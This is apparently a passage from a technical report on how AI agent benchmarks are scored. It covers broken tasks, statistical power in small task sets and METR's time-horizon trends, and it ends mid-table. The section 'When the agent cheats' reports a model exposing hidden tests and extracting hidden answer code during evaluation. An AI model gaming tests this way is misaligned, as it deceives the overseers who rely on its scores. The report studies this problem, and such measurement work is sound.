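Dong and colleagues compared scoring rules on 46 ALE-Bench models released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later. Requiring a model to match the contest winner split the top ten newer models into two tiers, but under that rule 89% of the older models scored zero on every contest. A pass mark chosen to separate the older models put the top ten newer models in one tier. Setting a separate pass mark for each contest, at the level half the older models reached, also left the newer top ten tied. Graded credit separated the models in both groups, with two tiers in one group and three in the other.

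This result concerns raising the bar on the same tasks. A new version of a benchmark usually adds new tasks as well, which Dong and colleagues did not simulate. Their evidence also rests mainly on ALE-Bench, where they had to estimate many of the release dates. The same comparison on four other sets of tasks was less favourable to graded credit:

| Tasks | Attempts that beat the reference | Tiers in top ten, pass/fail | Tiers in top ten, graded |
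|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster numerical programs) | 70.6% | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (faster existing code) | 36.3% | 4 | 4 |
| MLE-bench (data-science competitions) | 10.8% | 4 | 3 |
| METR's time-horizon tasks | 3.7% | 3 | Not available |

The SWE-fficiency row covers only seven models. Its official score is also continuous, but it weights failed tasks so heavily that it put all seven in one tier, separating them less well than pass/fail marking did. On MLE-bench, pass/fail marking already separated the agents well, and a few extreme results made the graded ranking less clear. Graded credit could add little on METR's tasks, because few attempts beat the human reference and the published scores are capped at that level. Graded credit seems worth adding when many attempts already exceed the pass mark.

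It also requires a task with something to measure. In Terminal-Bench 2's query-optimize task, the agent has to speed up a database query. The test measures the running time, checks that it is below a limit and discards the number. Dong and colleagues found that 18 of the benchmark's 89 tasks work this way. They reran 13 of them with four models and kept the measurements. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tied on passes. On a portfolio calculation that all three always passed, Opus 5's median speedup over the unimproved program was 10.9 times, compared with 1.3 times for the others. But across all 13 tasks, the measurements separated only one more pair of models than the pass counts did, and that result was borderline.

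None of the 30 sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks measures a quantity that would allow graded credit. Unless the maintainers rewrite the tasks to measure one, graded credit can't show whether pass/fail marking contributed to the benchmark's plateau.

### Failures that came mostly from broken tasks

The SWE-bench Verified plateau ended about six weeks after OpenAI described it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *claude mythos system card preview* notes that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. The commenter had assumed the benchmark saturated well below 100% and hadn't been sure 93.9% was possible. A model with that score must have passed most of the tasks that OpenAI's reviewers found faulty. So faulty tasks were only part of the cause of the plateau, and the earlier models also lacked some ability or knowledge.

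The evidence for SWE-bench Pro is clearer. The leading agent scored 80.3%, leaving about 144 of the 731 tasks unsolved. OpenAI had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and "not broken" was not the engineers' most common verdict on any of them. OpenAI then withdrew its advice to use the benchmark.

Repairing tasks is the strongest test, because agents should be able to pass a broken task once someone fixes it but should still fail a task beyond their ability. When Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-bench Pro, some tasks that no system had solved became passable, and Claude Opus 5 failed only about four of the 642 tasks that remained. Part of that success comes from a newer model, and some of the discarded tasks may have been hard as well as faulty. Even so, few of the old failures on the remaining tasks can reflect a lasting limit of the agents.

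### Failures that came from the agents

ARC-AGI-3 is the opposite case, with scores close to the bottom of the scale. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. These are not pass rates, because the score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. People had beaten every game, so broken tasks are an unlikely explanation for the low scores.

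ARC Prize used AI agents to compare 160 recorded games with a written strategy for each game, then had a person check the findings. Models often identified what an action did without working out how to use it. In the game cd82, the player must turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. By its sixth move, Opus 4.7 had identified that one action turned the container and another applied paint, but it never combined them and scored zero. Eight of the 11 people who tried the game finished it.

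Models also misinterpret their own successes. In ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. That level could be completed despite the error, but the second required pushing objects and matching shapes, and the model kept clicking on the targets instead.

These are the agents' mistakes, but an agent consists of a model and a scaffold, and the replays can't show which is responsible. A model may fail to build on an observation if its scaffold doesn't preserve the earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol. One setting kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and the other condensed long histories to fit in its memory. With both enabled, the model solved all six levels of cd82, where no frontier model on the official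 leaderboard had got past the first level.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program and check the program against what happened in the game. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, compared with 13.33% in the standard scaffold. The score is a little higher because they reran games that had scored below 80, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result.

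According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard scaffold, depending on how much reasoning the evaluators allowed. In a scaffold that used OpenAI's own memory features, it scored 99.9%, and it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting. When an agent fails sound tasks, evaluators should therefore try the same model in another scaffold before they call the failure a limit of the model.

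## Statistical power in small verified subsets

Checking tasks for flaws usually leaves fewer of them. SWE-bench Verified kept 500 of 2,294 tasks, CORE-Bench v1.1 has 39, and a cleaned version of τ-bench's airline tasks has 26. The remaining tasks may be fairer, but chance affects scores more when there are fewer tasks.

### Sampling error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger supply of similar questions. An agent that would pass 80% of the whole supply will pass a little more or less than 80% of any particular sample. The standard error is the typical size of that deviation. For an agent that scores S on n tasks, it is:

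SE = √(S(1 − S)/n)

About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate.

Comparing two agents adds a second source of error. If each is scored separately, on its own sample of n tasks, and both pass at a rate near S, the smallest difference the benchmark can reliably detect is:

D = 2.80 × √(2S(1 − S)/n)

The 2.80 is the sum of two numbers. The first, 1.96, keeps the chance of declaring a difference between two equal agents at 5%. The second, 0.84, gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size D, which statisticians call 80% power. At a pass rate of 80%, the formulas give:

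| Tasks | Standard error | 95% range around a score of 80% | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.8 points | 76–84% | 7 points |
| 89 | 4.2 points | 72–88% | 17 points |
| 50 | 5.7 points | 69–91% | 22 points |

Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many tasks. The 22-point figure for 50 tasks is rough, since an agent can score at most 20 points above 80%.

These calculations matter only if the score is used to estimate performance on other tasks. Kotawala (2026) points out in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* that the gap between two agents on the benchmark's own tasks is a fixed number that needs no statistical test. People who choose an agent or track AI progress nearly always care about other tasks.

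### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Two agents on a leaderboard normally attempt the same tasks. They tend to find the same ones hard, so some of the luck in which tasks the benchmark contains affects both scores equally and cancels out. A paired comparison uses this by looking only at tasks where one agent passes and the other fails. If d is the share of tasks with different results, the detectable difference is about:

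D = 2.80 × √(d/n)

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) works through a case in which two systems disagreed on 35 of 200 questions. The smallest gap that a paired comparison could reliably detect there is 8.3 points. The same calculation gives 4.4 points for neighbouring SWE-bench Verified entries, which typically disagree on 61 tasks, compared with 7 points if their scores are treated as independent. Dong and colleagues put the figure at 6.3 points with a stricter test that compares all pairs at once. Across 40 pairs of language models, Kotawala found that the paired method typically needed less than half as many questions as the method that treats scores as independent.

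With few tasks, it is better to calculate the probability exactly. If two agents are equally good, each task that only one of them solves is equally likely to favour either agent. The probability that all m of these tasks favour the same agent is 2 × (1/2)^m, which is 6.3% for five tasks and 3.1% for six. A lead therefore has to be at least six tasks to be significant at the 5% level. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) expresses this minimum as 6/n, which is 1.2 percentage points on 500 tasks and 12 on 50.

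For AssistantBench, a benchmark of web-research questions, the smallest detectable difference between two agent runs was 18.2 points on the 33 tasks used. The best and worst of its 32 runs were 15.2 points apart, so the benchmark could not distinguish any two of them.

In practice, each of two agents solves some tasks that the other fails, which increases the score gap needed to detect a difference between them. Srinivasan and Menzies used simulations to estimate the smallest difference that small benchmarks can detect with 80% power. They got 20.7 points for 48 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 30.2 points for the 50 τ-bench airline tasks. Agents disagree more haphazardly on the airline tasks, which probably explains the larger figure.

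Those 48 tasks come from Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a random 50-task subset that is cheaper to run. The highest-scoring run cost $170.78, and another that cost $34.16 scored 14.6 points lower. That seven-task difference was not significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. But Srinivasan and Menzies could conclude that the true difference was within 10 points either way for only 4.8% of pairs.

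### What removing tasks does to the comparison

Suppose agent A alone passes b tasks and agent B alone passes c. For larger numbers of disagreements, McNemar's paired test comes down to:

z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

The difference is significant at the 5% level when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The total number of tasks does not appear in the formula. Removing tasks that both agents fail or both pass increases the gap between their scores and the standard error by the same factor, so z stays the same.

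Removing tasks on which the agents disagree is different. If an auditor discards a share q of those at random, z shrinks to about √(1 − q) of its former size. In this example, A passes 400 of 500 tasks and B passes 375:

| Version | Both pass | Only A | Only B | Neither | A's score | B's score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 tasks | 350 | 50 | 25 | 75 | 80% | 75% | 0.005 |
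| 60 unpassable tasks removed | 350 | 50 | 25 | 15 | 90.9% | 85.2% | 0.005 |
| 300 tasks removed at random | 140 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 80% | 75% | 0.10 |

The p-value is the probability that two equally good agents would produce a split at least this uneven. Removing the 60 unpassable tasks corrects both scores and loses no evidence about which agent is better. Removing 300 tasks at random leaves both scores unchanged but turns a clear lead into one that chance could explain. Verification therefore reduces statistical power little when it removes only unpassable tasks, but a lot when it discards many usable ones.

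Two neighbouring entries on SWE-bench Verified typically disagree on 61 tasks. A random tenth of the benchmark, the size of SWE-bench Verified Mini, would contain about six of them. Even if all six favoured the same agent, the difference would barely be statistically significant.

The rule needs one qualification, because an agent sometimes passes a task that should be unpassable by remembering its answer. Suppose that A passed 15 of the 50 tasks only it passed in this way. Removing them leaves 35 against 25, and the p-value rises from 0.005 to about 0.25. The original p-value was lower because the test wrongly counted A's memorized answers as part of its lead.

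### Repeated runs

An agent can also pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open-weight models in two scaffolds, each with two settings for randomness. They ran each combination ten times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. An agent's best and worst scores across its ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

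Setting the model's randomness to zero did not make its runs much more consistent, because rounding and the way servers group requests still cause small differences. In two such runs on the task django-9296, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens (word fragments). It then searched a single file in one run and put its change in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

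Scores from repeated runs of the same agent typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With that much variation, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures treat the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified as fixed, so they do not include uncertainty about how the agents would compare on other tasks.

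Miller's formula includes both:

D = 2.80 × √((V + W/k)/n)

V is how much the agents' true difference varies from task to task, W is the two agents' combined run-to-run variation, and k is the number of runs. More runs reduce only the contribution of W. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one run to ten cuts the detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points, and unlimited runs would cut it only to about 6.6.

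### Related tasks

The formulas so far also assume that each task provides separate evidence. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from 12 Python projects, and an agent that knows one project well may do better on all its tasks. If m tasks come from each project and the results within a project have a correlation of r, the squared standard error grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1)r

The 500 tasks come from 12 projects, an average of about 42 per project. If results for tasks from the same project had a correlation of only 0.02, the variance of the average score would be 1.8 times as large, and the 500 tasks would carry about as much information as 275 unrelated ones. The 0.02 is assumed for illustration. The effect is larger when a few projects supply most of the tasks.

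Miller found that allowing for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Kotawala found a smaller change on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. Of the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten, the benchmark could not reliably separate four before the questions were grouped by subject and six afterwards.

Whether to make this correction depends on the claim. Someone choosing an agent to maintain Django can consider Django tasks alone, but someone claiming that an agent is better at software engineering needs evidence from many projects, and 12 is few. The τ-bench airline tasks have the same limitation, since they all share one policy and one database. Because tasks from the same project are related, removing ten from one large project loses less information than removing ten from ten different projects.

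### Hard tasks lost to screening

Screening can remove a larger share of the hard tasks than of the easy ones, as it did for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's reviewers expected only 45 of its 500 tasks to take more than an hour and 196 to take less than 15 minutes.

If two agents are scored separately on the 45 long tasks and both pass about half, their pass rates would have to differ by about 30 points before the comparison could reliably detect a difference. Even a large difference on these tasks barely changes the score on the whole benchmark. If a new agent passed 27 of them instead of 18, its overall score would rise by only 1.8 points, about the size of the run-to-run variation.

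Epoch AI adds that the screening favours clearly written issues with an unambiguous solution, which many real issues lack. Adding more tasks of the same kind would make the score more precise but would not correct that bias.

### Keeping tasks of middling difficulty

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes saving money by running new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts passed. If two agents each have an independent chance p of passing a task, their results differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is 0.5 and 18% when p is 0.1 or 0.9. A paired test relies on tasks where the results differ, so the tasks in the middle supply most of its evidence.

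Ndzomga tested the idea on Terminal-Bench 2 and seven benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. The Terminal-Bench data covered 101 agents, each with five attempts at every task. The method selected tasks using some agents' results, then predicted the full-benchmark scores and ranks of held-out agents. In different tests, these were a random fifth of the agents, all those with a particular scaffold, or those submitted later.

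The rankings held up much better than the scores. With the best selection method for each benchmark, Spearman's rank correlation averaged between 0.90 and 0.96, depending on which agents were held out. R², the share of the variation in full scores that the prediction explains, fell from 0.90 to 0.65 for new scaffolds and 0.54 for random groups of agents. Keeping only the middling tasks cut seven of the benchmarks by 44% to 70%:

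| Benchmark | All tasks | Tasks kept | Rank correlation, middling tasks | Rank correlation, random tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 39 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 21 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| τ-bench airline | 50 | 28 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

The figures for random selection are averages over 100 draws, and a single draw could do much worse, such as one on CORE-Bench Hard that gave a correlation of 0.59. Choosing the hardest tasks gave an average correlation of only 0.64 across benchmarks, because tasks that every agent fails don't help rank the agents. Choosing tasks from the middle range also failed on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, where only four of 65 tasks were in that range.

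These correlations somewhat overstate how well the method works. An agent's results on the selected tasks are also part of its full score, so the two rankings would agree to some extent even if the method were useless. The agents also differ widely in ability, and a subset can rank strong agents above weak ones without distinguishing agents of similar ability. Ndzomga recommends reporting only rankings from the reduced set, and rerunning all the tasks after a large jump in ability.

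The filter drops tasks that no agent can pass, but it does not check whether tasks are sound, so it would keep a task with an ambiguous instruction that half the agents happen to read the right way. It also drops the hardest sound tasks, which cost more to attempt. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, Srinivasan and Menzies found an average cost of $4.38 per attempt for tasks with pass rates below 30%, compared with $2.59 for tasks with middling pass rates. An estimate of the whole benchmark's cost based only on the middling tasks was about 20% too low.

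### The cleaned airline tasks

Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* selects tasks for soundness instead. It keeps 26 of the 50 airline tasks and excludes the 24 with known faults. In some of those, the expected answer contains the wrong passenger details or includes a cancellation that the policy forbids. In others, the customer wants to change a flight whose date has already passed.

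The cleaned page and the page for all 50 tasks, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, each list 13 agents. Nearly all the scores could come from five runs per task. The pages also give each agent's outcome consistency. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that pass a task. It is 1 if the agent always gets the same result on each task and 0 if it passes every task exactly half the time.

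An agent's score S and its consistency C are enough to calculate the standard error over n tasks:

SE = √((S(1 − S) − (1 − C)/4)/n)

The subtracted term is the average run-to-run variation, which leaves the variation in pass rates between tasks. Averaged over the agents on each page, the results are:

| | All 50 tasks | 26 cleaned tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 44% | 62% |
| Lowest and highest scores | 21.3% and 58.8% | 32.1% and 83.1% |
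| Average standard error | 4.8 points | 5.9 points |
| Smallest significant lead, one run per agent | 12 points | 23 points |

Removing almost half the tasks raised the standard error by about a quarter but widened the range of scores by more than a third. On this rough measure, the cleaned tasks separate strong agents from weak ones at least as well as the full set. The three highest scores are within 4.6 points of each other, too close for the cleaned tasks to settle their order. With a single run per agent instead of repeated runs, the smaller set needs a lead of 23 points to distinguish two agents.

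If the 13 agents are the same on both pages, they passed about a quarter of their attempts at the excluded tasks. So some of those tasks were passable, and removing them also removed some disagreements between agents. That is probably an improvement here, because passing a task with a wrong answer key can mean breaking the airline's policy. Correction also makes the agents look more dependable. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that, on a similar corrected subset, the average share of tasks passed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

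### Repair or removal, more tasks or more runs

Removing an unpassable task loses no evidence, but repairing it can add some, because some agents may pass the repaired version while others fail it. Repair is most valuable when the benchmark is small or the faulty tasks are the hard ones. If the 28 tasks repaired in Terminal-Bench had been deleted instead, 61 would have remained, and the smallest detectable difference between two agents scored separately at about 80% would have risen from 17 to 20 points.

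Removing a task is the better choice when nobody can agree on what a correct solution is, the necessary data has disappeared, or models have memorised the answer. It is also quicker, since no agent has to run again.

For a fixed number of attempts, new tasks improve precision more than repeated runs do, because new tasks reduce the contribution of both variance terms in Miller's formula. Ten runs of the 198 questions in Miller's example bring the detectable difference down to 7.5 points. One run of 1,980 questions takes the same number of attempts and brings it down to about 4 points.

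New tasks have to be written and checked, and adding more of the same kind may help very little. Liu and colleagues estimate that about 26,000 tasks like the existing ones would be needed to make a typical gap between neighbouring entries at the top of SWE-bench Verified statistically significant. About 900 would be enough for two agents that disagree on 54 of every 500 tasks, if one of them passes 60% of the tasks they disagree on. Tasks that divide the leading agents are much more useful for ranking them than extra tasks that they all pass. But developers should not choose tasks because a particular agent passes them, since that would bias the comparison in that agent's favour.

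Running each task more than once makes sense when sound tasks are scarce and agents often get different results on the same task. The extra runs add almost nothing for an agent that passes and fails the same tasks every time. Running the 45 long tasks in SWE-bench Verified ten times would give a much steadier score on those 45, but only new long tasks could show whether an agent's lead extends to other long tasks.

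## What corrected tasks do to claims about the pace of progress

When people make claims about the pace of AI progress, they may give an agent's level of ability at one time (such as a score of 80%), estimate the rate of improvement, or predict when agents will reach some level. Faulty tasks can make the level badly wrong and still leave the rate nearly right, as long as the error stays the same from one generation of agents to the next.

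### Which faults distort a trend

Suppose three successive agents truly succeed on 40%, 60% and 80% of a benchmark's tasks. Each kind of fault, acting alone, changes the measured scores differently:

| | First agent | Second agent | Third agent | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 40% | 60% | 80% | 40 points |
| 20% of tasks are unpassable | 32% | 48% | 64% | 32 points |
| 30% of tasks have weak tests that accept half of wrong attempts | 49% | 66% | 83% | 34 points |
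| The agents remember answers to 0%, 10% and 20% of tasks | 40% | 64% | 84% | 44 points |

Unpassable tasks lower every score by a fifth, so the third agent still scores twice as much as the first. The distortion is worse near the ceiling. From the first agent to the third, the true failure rate drops from 60% to 20%, a third of its old value, while the measured rate drops from 68% to 36%, about half. A perfect fourth agent would score 80%, and no later agent could score higher.

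If weak tests accept the same share of every agent's wrong attempts, they add nine points to the first agent's score and three to the third's, which makes progress look slower. On SWE-bench Verified, however, the original tests accepted a much larger share of Claude 4.5 Opus's wrong patches than of GPT-4o's. The gap between the two models was 51 points on those tests and 41 points on the SWE-ABS team's strengthened tests. If every newly rejected patch is wrong, the original tests exaggerated the improvement by about a quarter.

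Contamination can raise scores even when agents haven't improved. If all three agents had a true success rate of 40%, their scores would still have gone from 40% to 46% and then 52%. The risk grows over time because companies train later models on more recent text, which is more likely to include a public benchmark's solutions.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

The time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time, is the best-documented case of a trend that researchers have re-estimated after correcting tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 software and research tasks. The estimate has five steps:

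1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the average of their successful times as the task's length. The average is a geometric mean, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. Where no reliable times exist, an expert estimates the length. This was the case for 29% of the tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.
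2. An agent attempts every task several times, usually six to eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. A statistical program fits a curve that describes how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's time horizon.
5. Analysts plot each leading agent's horizon against its release date. The slope of the line through the points gives the doubling time, the number of days in which the horizon doubles.

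The curve in step 3 is:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as t grows. An agent with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1 should pass 80% of attempts at 15-minute tasks, 50% at one-hour tasks and 20% at four-hour tasks.

The curve averages over very different tasks. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about two and a quarter hours, always passed around a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long and always failed another third. A horizon cannot show whether the tasks an agent always fails are hard or broken.

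### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. It removed 15 tasks, added 73 and updated 53, redefining 40 of those and changing only the length estimate for the other 13. The usual reasons for removing or updating a task were a confusing description, a scoring error or an easy way to cheat. If those reasons applied to all 55 removed or redefined tasks, almost a third of the original 170 were faulty.

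The 73 new tasks all came from HCAST, a collection that had supplied part of the first set. They were not ready for the original study but later passed the quality checks. They helped raise the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, though only five of those 31 had measured human completion times.

Estimates for older models mostly fell, and those for newer models rose:

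| Model | Original estimate | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
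| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Lower estimates at the start and higher ones at the end make the trend line steeper. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, so the horizon grew by a factor of about 6.9 a year instead of 4.6. The estimate since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. The estimate since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of running those models on the new tasks.

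The choice of models also affects the measured pace of progress. Between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the old tasks and 6.5 times on the new ones, an increase of 13%. The fitted rate rose more, by 26%, because it also depends on the models in between, and METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models.

METR did not report how much of the change came from removing faulty tasks, repairing others or adding new ones. It did separate out the effect of its evaluation software, which it replaced at the same time. Moving the old tasks to the new software lowered Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 289 to 270 minutes, and changing the tasks then raised it to 320. For o3, the same two steps moved the estimate from 94 to 78 minutes and then to 121. The task changes therefore account for the whole rise in both models. At the early end of the trend, METR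 ran the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks with the old software, so the software change cannot explain the 35% fall in that model's horizon.

Among the task changes, the additions probably mattered most. METR added nearly five times as many tasks as it removed, and it thinks the new tasks likely follow a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Someone could use METR's public data to refit the trend without the 15 removed tasks and measure their effect alone. Until someone does, the shift from 165 to 131 days mainly shows how much a trend depends on which sound tasks it uses, and it is poor evidence about the effect of faulty ones.

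The new doubling time lies within the old estimate's margin of error, 129 to 211 days. But that margin allows for an entirely different set of tasks. Because the two versions share most of their tasks, the shift is larger than it looks next to that margin.

### What the analysis itself can change

In March 2026, METR published an analysis of the choices behind its estimates, partly because it had made a mistake. Its fitting program penalized steep curves, which made every curve too flat. This tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, so progress looked faster. Correcting the mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The 131-day figure predates the correction, so it is probably a little too short.

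A flat curve can also come from failures on easy tasks. Suppose an agent passes nine of ten attempts at one-minute tasks. The fitting program scores a curve by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each result. For the failure, a steep curve that predicted 99.9% success gets −6.9, and a flatter one that predicted 90% gets −2.3. The program therefore chooses the flatter curve, which lowers the predicted success rate on short tasks and raises it on very long ones. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours on which failures could lower the predicted rate for long tasks.

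METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model it had measured at the time, and counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a pass. This could only improve the model's record, yet its 50% horizon, the length of task it should complete half the time, fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. A broken short task that rejects correct work affects these estimates in the same way as a careless failure. Repairing such tasks could therefore lower the 50% horizon, the best-known estimate, for the strongest agents, even though the repairs only turn failures into passes.

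Other reasonable ways to fit the curve lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Noise in the human times is harder to correct. About 80% of single timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of experts' estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest agents. One rough correction lowered those horizons by about 30%, but the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

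The same analysis checked for contamination by dropping the tasks that METR had made public, about 15% of the set. Most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from just under 12 hours to just over seven. Nearly all of the drop came from a few tasks in RE-Bench, a collection of machine-learning research problems. On one of them, the previous Claude model had failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. RE-Bench tasks reward optimisation, at which Opus 4.6 is unusually good, so real skill is a more likely explanation than contamination. Even so, five tasks can move a leading model's estimate by 40%.

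Even with perfect tasks, one doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress as another. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the results of 26 models and estimated from the data how task difficulty rises with the time people need. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI models, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed the two-to-30-minute range after GPT-4, so a small gain in ability could have produced several doublings there. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

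### Why small error rates ruin estimates at high reliability

An agent that passes half of its attempts is of limited use on its own, so a 99% horizon would be more informative to many people. METR does not publish one. Estimating it would require many more tasks, and the result would be much more sensitive to broken tasks.

Suppose that 2% of the tasks of every length are unpassable. To pass a share p of all tasks, an agent must then pass p/0.98 of the sound ones. For the agent with a 60-minute horizon and a β of 1, reading the horizon directly from its pass rates gives:

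| Required success rate | Horizon on sound tasks | Horizon with 2% unpassable | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes | 57.6 minutes | −4% |
| 80% | 15 minutes | 13.5 minutes | −10% |
| 95% | 3.2 minutes | 1.9 minutes | −40% |
| 99% | 36 seconds | None | |

If two tasks in 100 are broken, even a perfect agent can pass only 98%, so it fails a 99% reliability requirement and its horizon would be zero. Broken tasks matter more at high reliability because they make up a larger share of the failures allowed. An agent may fail 50 tasks in 100 at 50% reliability, so two broken ones hardly count, but at 95% it may fail only five, including the two broken ones.

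An error rate of 2% is low for audited benchmarks. But a constant error rate distorts an exponential trend less than one would expect from the table. If the agents' curves are equally steep, it cuts every agent's 95% horizon by the same 40%, so the doubling time stays correct.

### When the agent cheats

The opposite error, accepting work that should fail, has caused the widest disagreement over a single estimate. METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks in June 2026, before the model's release, and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

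The estimate depends almost entirely on how the evaluators mark these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, the standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as passes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each way of handling a cheating attempt introduces a different error. Marking it as a failure may underestimate the model's ability, because the model might also have solved the task honestly. Marking it as a pass credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving it out removed all the data for several of the long tasks, and the long tasks determine where a strong agent's curve crosses 50%.

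At 131 days per doubling, the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours equals about 20 months of progress. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It based its judgement that the model was not far ahead of its rivals partly on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in capabilities. That judgement is sensible for one model, but it cannot serve as evidence for the trend because it relies partly on the trend.

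The problem extends beyond cheating. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Six months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities involved in AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### What remains of the rise on SWE-bench Pro

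Coding scores have a fixed maximum, so faulty tasks can distort their trend more than they distort time-horizon trends. The largest recent rise was on SWE-bench Pro, where the score went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or from about 170 to 587 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI's engineers judged 249 of those tasks broken, which leaves 482.

The scores alone do not show how many passes came from broken tasks, but they limit how much of the gain those tasks could explain. In the worst case for progress, the early agent passed only sound tasks and the later one passed every broken task. The early agent would then have passed 170 of the 482 sound tasks (35%) and the later one 338 (70%). The rise would shrink from 57 points to 35, but the score would still double.

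Under the assumptions most favorable to progress, the later agent passed all 482 sound tasks, and the early agent passed the 69 or so tasks whose main fault was a test that checks too little. Only 101 of the early agent's passes would then be on sound tasks, and the score would rise from 21% to 100%, or 79 points. If each agent did as well on broken tasks as on sound ones, the published rise of 57 points is exactly right.

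The minimum rise is larger if fewer tasks are broken:

| Count of broken tasks | Number | Smallest possible rise on sound tasks |
|---|---|---|
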